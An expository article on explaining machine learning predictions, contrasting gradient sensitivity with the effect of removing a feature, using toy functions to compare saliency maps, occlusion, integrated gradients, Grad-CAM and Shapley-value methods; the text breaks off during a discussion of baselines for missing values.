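# Counterfactual and gradient-based explanations: would the prediction change if a feature were absent?

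## Two questions about a feature: how sensitive, and what if it were absent

Gradient-based and counterfactual explanations are two families of methods for explaining why a machine learning model produced a particular output. A gradient-based explanation measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in one part of the input. A counterfactual explanation compares the actual output with the output the model would have given if part of the input had been different or missing. Researchers apply both to models that label images, score loan applications or sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Such models learn their behaviour from data and may contain millions of internal numbers, so nobody can find the reason for a decision by reading the program.

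Methods of both kinds usually give each feature a score that people call its "importance", but the scores measure different things. An applicant whom a bank has turned down probably wants to know whether the decision would have been different without some fact about her. The gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in a feature, and it can be zero even for a fact that decided the case.

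### Gradient, baseline and removal effect

Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a score f(x), for example the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. Each xᵢ is an input feature, such as a pixel, a token (a word or piece of a word in numerical form), or a column in a table.

The gradient for feature i is the rate at which the score changes for an infinitesimal change in xᵢ, with every other feature held fixed:

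gradient for i = limit, as ε goes to 0, of [f(x with ε added to xᵢ) − f(x)] / ε

This is what "sensitivity" means below. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to explain image classifiers. They computed the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel and displayed the gradients' sizes as an image called a saliency map. A single backward pass yields all the values, so the method takes very little compute.

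The other quantity needs one more ingredient, a baseline: the value bᵢ that stands in for the feature's absence. The removal effect is then

removal effect of i = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to bᵢ)

The simplest way to test a feature's absence is to replace one feature at a time with zero and record the change in the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) call this Occlusion-1 in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify using a baseline by observing that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause.

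Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, whatever the sums, so a spare dollar should go into the second. If the investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the predicted capital is $115,000. Removing the first investment lowers that total by $105,000, and removing the second lowers it by $10,000. (The paper prints $1,000 for the last figure, but its own total requires $10,000.) The first investment therefore has by far the larger removal effect, even though the second has the larger gradient.

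The slope of a linear model like this one is the same everywhere, so multiplying it by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the exact effect of removing the feature. Either number can then be calculated from the other, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the distinction as vanishing for such models. That is right only in a limited sense, because "where should the next dollar go?" and "where did the capital come from?" still have different answers.

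### Two functions on which the answers come apart

Even that conversion fails with a nonlinear model, and one input is enough to show this. Both examples below use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard component of neural networks that returns its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise.

Sundararajan and colleagues supply the first function, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), and the input x = 2, where the output is 1 because ReLU(−1) is 0. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from then on, so its gradient at x = 2 is 0. But setting x to the baseline of 0 lowers the output to 0, so the removal effect is 1, the entire output. This is usually called saturation. The feature has already raised the output to its maximum, so a small change in the feature makes no difference.

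The opposite failure, a large gradient with a small removal effect, can occur when a function stays flat and then rises steeply. Take g(x) = 10·ReLU(x − 2) at x = 2.01. The gradient is 10, but the output is only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Setting x to 0 brings the output to 0, so the removal effect is 0.1. At x = 1.99 the gradient is 0, so between these two points it jumps by 10 while the output changes by 0.1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) contains an earlier example of this kind, a ReLU that switches on at x = 10. Just past the threshold, at x = 10 + ε, multiplying the gradient by the input assigns x a contribution of 10 + ε, although the output has risen by only ε.

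Multiplying slope by distance, which was exact for the two investments, gives 0 for f, where the true figure is 1, and 20.1 for g, where the true figure is 0.1. Ancona and colleagues write the exact removal effect as the feature's distance from a zero baseline times the mean gradient between zero and its actual value. For f, the slope is 1 over the first half of the distance from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so the mean is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1. For g, the slope is 0 until the last 0.01, where it is 10, so the effect is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The gradient at x is only one of the slopes being averaged, and it need not be close to the mean. Integrated gradients, a method that also averages slopes, grew out of this problem.

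The gradient is still a correct measurement. At x = 2, small changes to x do not change the output of f, and someone at 2.01 on g who can add one more unit will gain 10. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that the gradient always gives the right answer about a model's behaviour under small enough changes, while integrated gradients and Shapley values, which divide a total difference among the features, may not. Covert and Lee (2022) say in their lecture slides, *Propagation-based explanations*, that no explanation is wrong, but "some procedures are misaligned with user questions".

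Gradients are especially poorly suited to features that can take only discrete values. If a column can hold only 0, 1 or 2, a very small change to it has no meaning. A neural network still has a slope at 1, but no applicant has the value 1.001. Words and yes-or-no facts have the same problem, and they are often what people ask about.

Unlike the gradient, removal has the weakness of depending on a baseline. With the same f and x = 2, changing the baseline from 0 to 1 reduces the removal effect from 1 to 0, because f(1) is also 1. A removal effect is therefore incomplete if reported without its baseline.

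### Finding something absent and making it absent

Looking at the outputs in cases where the feature happens to be missing generally answers a different question from what effect its absence has. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Causal Machine Learning*, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's example of a lawn sprinkler, the season, the rain and a slippery pavement.

Some made-up figures help. Say that half the year is dry and half is wet. In the dry half the sprinkler runs on 90% of days and rain falls on 10%. In the wet half the sprinkler runs on 10% of days and rain falls on 70%. Within each half the two are unrelated, and either one makes the pavement slippery. Someone who looks only at days when the sprinkler is off will find the pavement slippery on 64% of them, because nine in ten of those days belong to the wet season. Someone who walks over and turns the sprinkler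 off for the whole year will find it slippery on 40% of days. In symbols,

P(slippery | sprinkler = off) = 0.64

P(slippery | do(sprinkler = off)) = 0.40

The *do* marks an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. For example, the season normally affects whether the sprinkler is on. Intervening on the sprinkler removes that effect, but the season still affects the rain.

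The same difference arises with models. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) imagine training photographs in which cars and bicycles often appear together (a correlation of 0.8), and a classifier that detects bicycles without relying on cars. Photographs without cars will get lower bicycle scores on average because fewer of them contain bicycles. Editing the cars out of photographs that contain bicycles hardly changes the scores, and only this edit isolates the cars' effect on the classifier's output.

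The removal effect is an intervention in this sense, do(xᵢ = bᵢ), and is easy to carry out. The analyst overwrites one cell of the input, leaves the rest of the row unchanged, and runs the model again.

### The unit and the operation

The bicycle example replaced a tiny change with a complete removal, and it also replaced pixels with cars. A car is a concept, meaning an attribute that a person can name and that is usually spread over many input features. "Rude service" in a restaurant review is another, since a customer can describe it at length without using either word. The size of the change and the kind of feature are separate choices, and all four combinations exist, but people debating explanations often assume that anyone who objects to gradients must want concepts.

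*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV, which uses derivatives to measure how the score responds to a slight change in a concept's direction inside the network. Goyal and colleagues' causal concept effect measures the average change in output when an intervention switches a concept from absent to present, so it uses a finite change instead of a derivative.

| Unit explained | Derivative: a vanishingly small change | Finite change: present against absent |
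|---|---|---|
| Input feature | Saliency map | Occlusion-1 |
| Concept | TCAV | Causal concept effect |

Asking either question about a concept instead of an individual pixel or word does not fix the question's problems. *Best of both worlds* (2021) makes this point about TCAV: saturation affects concept derivatives too, and a high value does not measure how much the concept contributed to the decision. Moving from sensitivity to absence is also harder for concepts, because no single pixel or word holds "car" or "rude service", so the analyst must produce a version of the photograph or review that lacks it.

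"Local" and "global" have two senses in this literature. Ancona and colleagues use them for the size of the change, so they call gradients "local" and removal "global". Goyal and colleagues call an explanation "global" if it covers a whole class of cases and "local" if it covers a single case. Occlusion-1 is a local method in this second sense.

### Two senses of "counterfactual explanation"

The word "counterfactual" has a worse ambiguity. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell did much to popularise the phrase "counterfactual explanation" in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their model example, a bank writes to a loan applicant that it refused the loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and would have approved it at £45,000. Ideally, such an explanation describes the "closest possible world" with a different outcome, meaning the smallest change to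 the input that would flip the decision. Kaddour and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem of finding the input closest to x among those the model classifies differently from x. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) stresses the practical purpose of these explanations, which is to tell the applicant what to do next time.

In the other sense, someone first specifies a change, such as removing the mention of rude service or changing the sex on a form, and the explanation is whether and how the model's output changes. From here on, "counterfactual" means the effect of one stated change, which is closer to how the literature on causality uses the word. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, keep the two senses apart by calling the smallest-change type "contrastive".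 Even two senses may be too few, since Amgoud and Cooper (2026) distinguish five types in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*.

A rule in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. The output is 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 1. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has both a job and savings, or who has a guarantor. The bank refuses an applicant who has only a job. The smallest changes that would reverse the decision are acquiring savings or acquiring a guarantor. The removal effect of her job is zero, because the bank would have refused her without it too.

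The smallest-change sense is in some ways closer to the gradient than to removal. Simonyan and colleagues interpret a large gradient as marking the pixels that need the least change to move the score the most. Wachter and colleagues point out that adversarial perturbations, barely visible alterations that make an image classifier switch labels, are "a counterfactual by a different name". Such an alteration removes nothing that a person could point to. But the smallest change that flips a prediction may be large, and the gradient can miss it. If a bank approved applicants whenever the function f from earlier was at least 0.5, an applicant at x = 2 would lose her approval as soon as x fell below 0.5, a drop of just over 1.5. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, so it doesn't show that this drop would change the decision.

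## The case for gradients

Gradients remain popular, for good reasons, despite failures like those on the two toy functions. A gradient is computed at the actual input, so nobody has to decide what a missing pixel or a missing word looks like. One backward pass gives the values for all features, whereas Occlusion-1 needs a separate run of the model for each feature, so a 224 × 224 image takes 50,176 runs plus one for the original. Removing a feature can also add noise unrelated to that feature. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that when the score drops, it is hard to tell whether the missing feature or the noise caused it.

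In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined the explanation of a single classification as the gradient of the predicted probability at that data point. The sign for each feature shows whether raising it would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows how strongly. They wrote that such an explanation "follows the given model precisely by definition". Some earlier methods had left features out and retrained the model for every set of omitted features. Baehrens and colleagues instead described the effect of moving a data point in any direction, including directions that change several features at once.

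Their largest test concerned chemicals that cause mutations in DNA. They trained a classifier on 2,000 compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures, and computed gradients for another 4,512. They then ranked the substructures by average gradient. Nine of the ten known to cause mutations came near the top, and the five known to counteract them had an average rank of 138. An epoxide is a group of atoms that usually makes a compound mutagenic, but chemists already knew that steroids are immune to it. Accordingly, the gradients for epoxides were just below zero in almost all steroids and positive in almost all other compounds. This is good evidence that the signs of the gradients were meaningful. However, a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and substructure counts change only by whole numbers. The experiment did not check whether deleting a whole epoxide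 from the description would change the prediction by the amount the gradient implied.

Simonyan and colleagues reached the same quantity from linear models, where a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its influence. They reasoned that a linear function approximates the network near any given image, and that the weights of this function are the gradients. They also used saliency maps to locate objects, with a network trained only on image labels. In a 2013 localisation contest, this method had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained with location data. The maps therefore contained information about where the object was, although locating an object is a different task from measuring what the prediction depends on.

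### When the slope gives the removal effect

For a linear model, as with the two investments, gradient times distance is exactly the removal effect. For other models, Taylor's theorem gives the size of the error. Hold every other feature fixed, write h(t) for the output when feature i has the value t, and let d = xᵢ − bᵢ be the distance to the baseline. If h is smooth, then

h(bᵢ) = h(xᵢ) − d·h′(xᵢ) + (d²/2)·h″(c), for some c between bᵢ and xᵢ

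and therefore

removal effect of i = h(xᵢ) − h(bᵢ) = d·h′(xᵢ) − (d²/2)·h″(c)

The term d·h′(xᵢ) is the gradient times the distance, and the rest is the error. The second derivative h″ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. If the absolute value of the curvature never exceeds M between the two points, the error is at most Md²/2. This bound grows with the square of the distance because over a longer distance the slope can change more, and the effect of that change also accumulates for longer.

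The function h(t) = t² has a slope of 6 at t = 3 and a curvature of 2 everywhere. Moving from t = 3 to a baseline of 2, gradient times distance estimates the removal effect as 6, while the true effect is 9 − 4 = 5, an error of 1. With a baseline of 0, the distance is three times as large, the estimate is 18 and the true effect is 9, so the error is 9, nine times as large.

The argument is different for ReLU networks, because their slope is constant except at kinks, where it jumps. Each kink between the baseline and the input adds an error equal to the jump in slope times the kink's distance from the baseline. For g(x) = 10·ReLU(x − 2) with a baseline of 0, the slope jumps by 10 at a distance of 2, so the error is 20, which is the whole gap between the estimate of 20.1 and the true effect of 0.1.

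A gradient alone therefore does not limit how large the effect of removing a feature might be. If the curvature is also known to stay below M, the effect lies within Md²/2 of the gradient times the distance d. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes more generally that common explanations of single predictions are uninformative about a function under weak or no assumptions, but become informative if the function is assumed to be robust or simple. The paper also conjectures that only functions that are already simple have useful explanations of this sort at every data point.

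### Saturation in real networks

Baehrens and colleagues already knew that a gradient can vanish at a point where the feature matters. They described a cluster of data points with another class on either side. The probability peaks at the centre of the cluster, so the gradient there is zero, although moving far enough left or right would change the class. They proposed using second derivatives at such points, which identify the relevant feature but not a direction. This doesn't work in a completely flat region, where the second derivatives are also zero.

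Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, found that flat regions are common. They ran Inception, a 22-layer image classifier, on copies of thirty random photographs at every brightness from black to normal. The score for the top class always levelled off before full brightness, and for most photographs it levelled off at about 20% of full brightness. The logits, the raw scores that the network's last step turns into probabilities, levelled off as well, so the upper limit of 1 on probabilities does not by itself explain the result.

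One photograph showed a reflex camera, which the network recognised with a score of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of or above the camera. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the gradient map was a bad guide to what the score depended on. The map may still have been correct about sensitivity, since small changes to the background might have moved the score more than small changes to the camera.

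*Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post from Unofficial Google Data Science, gives the example of a fireboat photograph. Multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value and adding the results gives 0.000046, far below the score of 0.999961. The post also argues that gradients do have a baseline, a slightly altered copy of the input, and that this baseline is "too close".

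### Integrated gradients, step by step

If the score rises mostly between black and 20% brightness, the gradients in that range should count too. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues developed further in 2017, includes them.

1. Choose a baseline b with a score near zero, such as a black image.
2. Draw a straight line from b to the input x. The point a fraction α of the way along it is b + α(x − b).
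3. Compute the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line.
4. For each feature, average these gradients and multiply the average by xᵢ − bᵢ.

With infinitely many points, the average becomes an integral:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point b + α(x − b)] dα

In practice, 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5%. With only one point, at the input itself, the method reduces to the gradient times the distance.

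The scores have a property called completeness:

IG₁(x) + … + IGₙ(x) = f(x) − f(b)

Each tiny step along the line from baseline to input changes every feature a little, and the change in the output is the sum of each feature's change times its slope. Adding up all the steps gives the full difference in output between input and baseline. Integrated gradients adds up each feature's share separately, so the feature totals must sum to that difference. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that this property, called completeness, gives the size and sign of a score their meaning.

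For the saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the integrated gradients score is the mean slope of 0.5 times the distance of 2, which equals 1. Removing the feature also changes the output by 1. The two always agree when there is only one feature, because completeness requires the scores to sum to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline.

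The method also helped with text. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, a language model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307 as the next word after "the shareholders claimed more". Integrated gradients gave "more" a score of 0.6609, while the plain gradient gave it −0.0009. The integrated gradients of the four words sum to 0.5322, close to the predicted probability.

### Scores that add up are not removal effects

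With two features, completeness and removal can conflict. For f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), both features equal α along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The slope for x₁ is x₂, or α, which averages 1/2 as α goes from 0 to 1, so x₁ scores 1/2. By symmetry x₂ also scores 1/2, and the scores add up to the output of 1. But setting either feature to zero makes the product zero, so each removal effect is 1. Those effects depend on the outputs at (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are not on the line.

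Now take x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂, which is 1 whenever either feature is 1. At (1, 1), removing one feature doesn't change the output, because the other is enough to keep it at 1. The slope for x₁ along the line is 1 − α, and its average is again 1/2. Suppose one bank lends only to applicants who have both a job and savings, and another lends to anyone who has either. An applicant with both would get the same integrated gradients at the two banks, but if she lost her savings, only the first would deny her the loan.

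Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a third function, which returns the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3). Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the first number is always smaller, so it receives the entire score of 1 and the second receives 0. Yet setting the second number to zero would change the output from 1 to 0.

| Function and input (baseline 0) | Gradient × distance | Integrated gradients | Removal effects |
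|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

On the two functions in the middle rows, the plain gradient gives the right removal effects and integrated gradients does not. Both functions are linear in each feature separately, so the Taylor error is zero. Integrated gradients fixes saturation, but it does so by dividing the total change in the prediction among the features, and removal effects need not add up to that total.

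The size of a removal effect depends on whether features combine through "and" or "or". *Gradients of Counterfactuals* calls this a common pitfall and treats it as a point in favour of integrated gradients, though it concedes that attributions cannot represent such interactions. But whether an applicant would have got the loan without her savings depends on how her savings combine with the other features.

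Sundararajan and colleagues defended their method with axioms because they thought experiments could not distinguish a bad explanation from a badly behaved model or an unnatural input. A method must integrate gradients along some path, or average over several paths, if it satisfies completeness, gives zero to features the function ignores, preserves linear combinations of models, and gives the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function. Among single paths, only the straight line always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms lead to this method, but each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. None of these axioms addresses what would happen if one feature were absent.

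Integrated gradients also requires an invented input, the baseline, which the plain gradient doesn't need. According to *FRInGe* (2026), different baselines can produce qualitatively different explanations, and much recent work tries to choose better ones. *IG2* (2024) starts from an example of a different class, and other methods start from a mask token that the model has learned to treat as a missing feature. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages over baselines at different points on the line from the original baseline to the input. With uniform sampling, the saturated function's score falls from 1 to 0.25, because the method now compares the function's output with its average along the line, 0.75, instead of its output at zero.

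Other researchers use large generative networks to create more realistic images between baseline and input. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) defends the older method's theoretical basis. It argues that the generative methods require a lot of computation and often build their paths in ways that break the axioms or optimise the same metric used to test them.

### Making the slope steadier

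Gradients in deep networks are also noisy. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes "shattered gradients", which change much faster than the prediction and look locally like white noise. In the worst case, the number of jumps in a ReLU network's gradient grows exponentially with depth. Two nearly identical images with nearly identical scores can therefore have quite different saliency maps.

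*SmoothGrad* (2017) deals with this by adding random noise to many copies of the input and averaging their gradients. The maps look cleaner, and training the network on noisy data cleans them further, although the paper offers only a plausibility argument that noisy gradients caused the noise in the original maps. The average is the exact gradient of a different function, the model's output averaged over the noise. For the saturated function at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 1 moves about 16% of the copies below 1, where the slope is 1, so the smoothed gradient is 0.16 instead of 0. With a standard deviation of 0.25, it is practically zero again. Smoothing therefore helps in a flat region only if the noise is large enough. Even then, multiplying 0.16 by the distance of 2 gives 0.32, while removing the feature changes the output by 1.

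Another option is to change the model. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks to have less curvature and found that their explanations changed less when random noise was added to the input. The plain gradient was the least stable of the five methods it compared. Curvature also determines the Taylor error, so this kind of training should bring gradient times distance closer to the removal effect, but stability under noise is not a measure of that. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) goes further and uses a training criterion that enlarges the regions in which a network's derivatives are provably stable. If one of these regions contained both the input and the baseline, the gradient would predict the removal effect almost perfectly, but a baseline that turns a pixel black may be well outside the input's region.

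Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small input changes chosen to cause errors, has a related effect. If an adversary can change each pixel by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to move every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the network's error. To a first approximation, this raises the error by ε times the sum of the gradients' absolute values. Training against the adversary therefore penalises that sum, and penalties of this form tend to push small values to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) uses this to explain why such networks have sparse saliency maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. These methods are of little use for explaining a decision already made, because retraining produces a different model, which might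 have decided differently.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, changed how gradients are computed in language models so that a matrix of the modified gradients, multiplied by the input, reproduces a model's prediction almost exactly. This worked on several open models, including one with 70 billion parameters. But each matrix applies to only one input sequence, so removing a word would require a new matrix. Similarly, freezing x₂ at 1 in the product x₁·x₂ gives the right output at (1, 1) but doesn't show how the output depends on x₂.

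Gradients are appealing here in large part because they take little compute. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses a modified gradient-times-input rule to study language models' failures, and processes many targets in parallel to reduce the number of backward passes. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) argues that methods that trace a model's internal mechanisms give finer detail but require substantially more compute.

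### One procedure, different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, argue that gradients and feature removal are versions of the same procedure. The procedure makes altered copies of an input, fits a linear model to the original model's outputs on those copies, and reports the linear model's coefficients. They prove that eight popular methods follow this procedure. The methods differ in which copies they use (the neighbourhood) and in how they measure the linear model's fit.

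For the plain gradient, the copies differ from the input by random noise that shrinks towards zero, and the linear model is fitted to the slopes. Keeping the noise at a fixed size gives SmoothGrad. For integrated gradients with a zero baseline, each copy is the whole input scaled by a random fraction. For occlusion, the copies have features switched fully on or off, and the linear model is fitted to outputs instead of slopes. Occlusion's neighbourhood differs from the gradient's in shape as well as size, so widening the gradient's neighbourhood never gives occlusion.

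They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Unless the model is itself linear, an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood will fit badly in some other. They illustrate this with a neural network that predicts countries' life expectancy from 20 features. For 100 data points, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, counting a smaller change as better. The results depended largely on how they altered the features. Occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when they replaced features with zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise.

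Han and colleagues recommend gradients for continuous features because they hold that an explanation of a linear model should return its coefficients. Gradients return the coefficients themselves, while occlusion returns each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. This criterion favours the slope question from the start. In the investment example, occlusion would fail it for reporting dollar amounts, even though those amounts tell the investor where her capital came from. For yes-or-no features, Han and colleagues recommend occlusion and call the gradient methods invalid. Someone who asks about absence has in effect already chosen a neighbourhood. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) takes a similar position, that gradient maps are useful for quick inspection and debugging, but testing what a model relies on requires running it again on altered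 inputs.

### A reversed gradient called a counterfactual

The two questions have also become mixed up in the names of methods. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used way of drawing coarse heatmaps for image classifiers. The late layers of such a network produce grids of numbers called feature maps, and each map responds to some pattern in different parts of the image. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of one class's logit with respect to every cell of a feature map and averages the results into a single weight for that map. It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together, and sets negative totals to zero, which leaves a heatmap of the regions that support the class.

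In the same paper, Selvaraju and colleagues produce "counterfactual explanations" by reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging them. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the reversed map for "cat" should highlight the regions that lower the network's score for "cat". They say that removing the concepts in the highlighted regions would make the network more confident in the class.

Reversing the sign of the gradients reverses the sign of every total, so the new map shows exactly the negative totals that the ordinary map set to zero. These mark where the network's response lowers the score for "cat", according to the gradients. The method never uses an image without the dog, so the map does not show what the score would be if the dog were removed. The prediction about removal is a first-order estimate and, like any other, can fail because of saturation. It could also be right for a reason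 the map does not measure, since removing the dog lowers the logit for "dog", which raises the probability of "cat" even if the logit for "cat" stays the same.

The paper supports the idea with one illustration. It compares ordinary Grad-CAM maps with the effects of covering patches of the image, and finds an average rank correlation of 0.254, but it reports no such comparison for the reversed maps. Running the network once more, on a copy of the picture with the dog painted out, would test the claim about the cat.

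## The case for removing input features, and what "absent" can mean

Defenders of removal would recommend a test like painting out the dog in every case. They hold that a feature's importance is the difference its presence makes, so they measure it by removing the feature and running the model again. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) calls this subtractive counterfactual reasoning and traces it to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which one looks for a cause by comparing two cases that differ in only one circumstance. Unlike a gradient, removal works under saturation and for yes-or-no features.

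For images, the usual version is occlusion, often of a whole patch at a time. The version for text is erasure, which deletes a word and compares the outputs. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) extends erasure to a language model's whole response. The model answers a prompt, and the researchers then delete one word of the prompt at a time and compute how probable the same answer remains. With L for the average log-probability per token of the original answer,

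influence of word k = |L(prompt without word k) − L(full prompt)|

If removing a word lowers L from −0.2 to −0.7, the influence is 0.5, and the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities falls to about 0.61 times its original value. The absolute value discards the direction of the change, so a word that made the answer less likely counts as much as one that made it more likely.

As with occlusion, each deletion needs its own run. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates the effects of all n tokens in a prompt. The number of runs it needs depends on the tolerated error, not on n, but it works only if the model satisfies a stability condition.

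### How to remove, which output to watch, how to summarise

Covert and colleagues show that 26 existing methods differ in only three choices, each of which can be made independently of the others.

Most models need a value for every feature, so an analyst who wants to remove some needs a rule that gives an output for any subset of the features. Some methods replace the removed values with zeros or another default, some fill the gap with a generative model, and some average the output over values from the data. Others train a separate model for every subset, but then the outputs no longer come from the model being explained. Covert and colleagues require that the output not depend on the removed values. Blurring part of a photograph fails this requirement because a blurred object, such as a mountain, can still be recognizable.

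The next choice is which output to measure. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a 0.8 probability of repaying, and 0.6 without her savings. A method that measures the change in the prediction shows that her savings counted in her favour, raising the probability by 0.2. If she then defaults, a method that measures the change in the loss shows that her savings made the prediction worse, because the log loss, a standard measure of error, is 1.61 with them and 0.92 without. Other methods average the loss over a whole dataset, which describes the model in general rather than her case.

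The last step is to summarize the model's outputs across subsets of features, since 20 features have 1,048,576 subsets, too many to read individually. The simplest method removes each feature in turn from the full set, as occlusion does, but Covert and colleagues point out that this neglects interactions between features.

### Two features that can replace each other

The function max(a, b), which returns the larger of two numbers, shows how removing one feature at a time can mislead. At the input (1, 1), with 0 standing for absence, removing a leaves max(0, 1) = 1 and removing b leaves max(1, 0) = 1, so each removal effect is 0. But removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Someone who looked only at the single removals would wrongly conclude that the output depends on neither feature. This is overdetermination, which is also a problem for philosophical theories of causation.

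Adding features to an empty input has the opposite problem. Each feature alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so both get a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the output.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of a joint venture, averages over these possibilities. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in S are present. Then

Shapley value of i = average, over all orders in which the features could arrive, of [v(those before i, together with i) − v(those before i)]

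Features a and b can be added in two orders. In each order, the first feature raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each feature therefore gets (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, and the two values sum to the full change of 1.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies completeness and three other properties: interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes the output gets 0, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. Other rules are possible if completeness is dropped. The Banzhaf value, for example, averages a feature's contribution over all subsets of the other features instead of over all orders. For a model that outputs the largest of three numbers, each Shapley value at (1, 1, 1) is 1/3, while each Banzhaf value is 1/4, so the Banzhaf values sum to 3/4 instead of 1.

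But the Shapley value of 1/2 answers the question of how much a feature would add on average if the features arrived in random order. That is a way of dividing credit. It does not say whether the output would have been different without the feature. The product of two features at (1, 1) also gives 1/2 to each, so Shapley values, like integrated gradients, cannot tell the bank that requires both a job and savings from the one that accepts either. (The two methods do sometimes differ: for the smaller of two numbers at (1, 3), integrated gradients gave all the credit to the first, and Shapley values split it equally.)

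At the bank that accepts either savings or a job, an applicant with both should hear that she would still have got the loan without her savings, but not if she had lost her job as well. Methods that search for sets of features can find this. One method in Covert and colleagues' catalogue looks for the set whose removal minimizes the remaining output plus a penalty λ for each feature removed. For max(a, b) at (1, 1), this total is 1 with nothing removed, 1 + λ with one feature removed, and 2λ with both removed, so the search selects both features for any λ below 1/2.

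### What stands in for a missing value

These calculations all used 0 to mean "absent". This is often a bad choice for data about people, because an income of 0 is itself information. With any fixed baseline, a feature that already has the baseline value can also never receive credit, so if black means "absent", an explanation can't credit a black cat's color.

SHAP, the best-known family of methods based on Shapley values, instead averages over values from the data, but researchers disagree about which values to use. One option, here called independent removal, draws the missing values from the data without regard to the remaining ones. Conditional removal draws them only from cases that match the remaining values.

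*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a small example to distinguish the two. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so its output depends only on x₁. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. The table gives the outputs and Shapley values for the input (1, 1), with a fixed baseline of 0 added for comparison.

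| Stand-in for a missing value | Output, neither known | Output, only x₁ known | Output, only x₂ known | Output, both known | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent draw | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional draw | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

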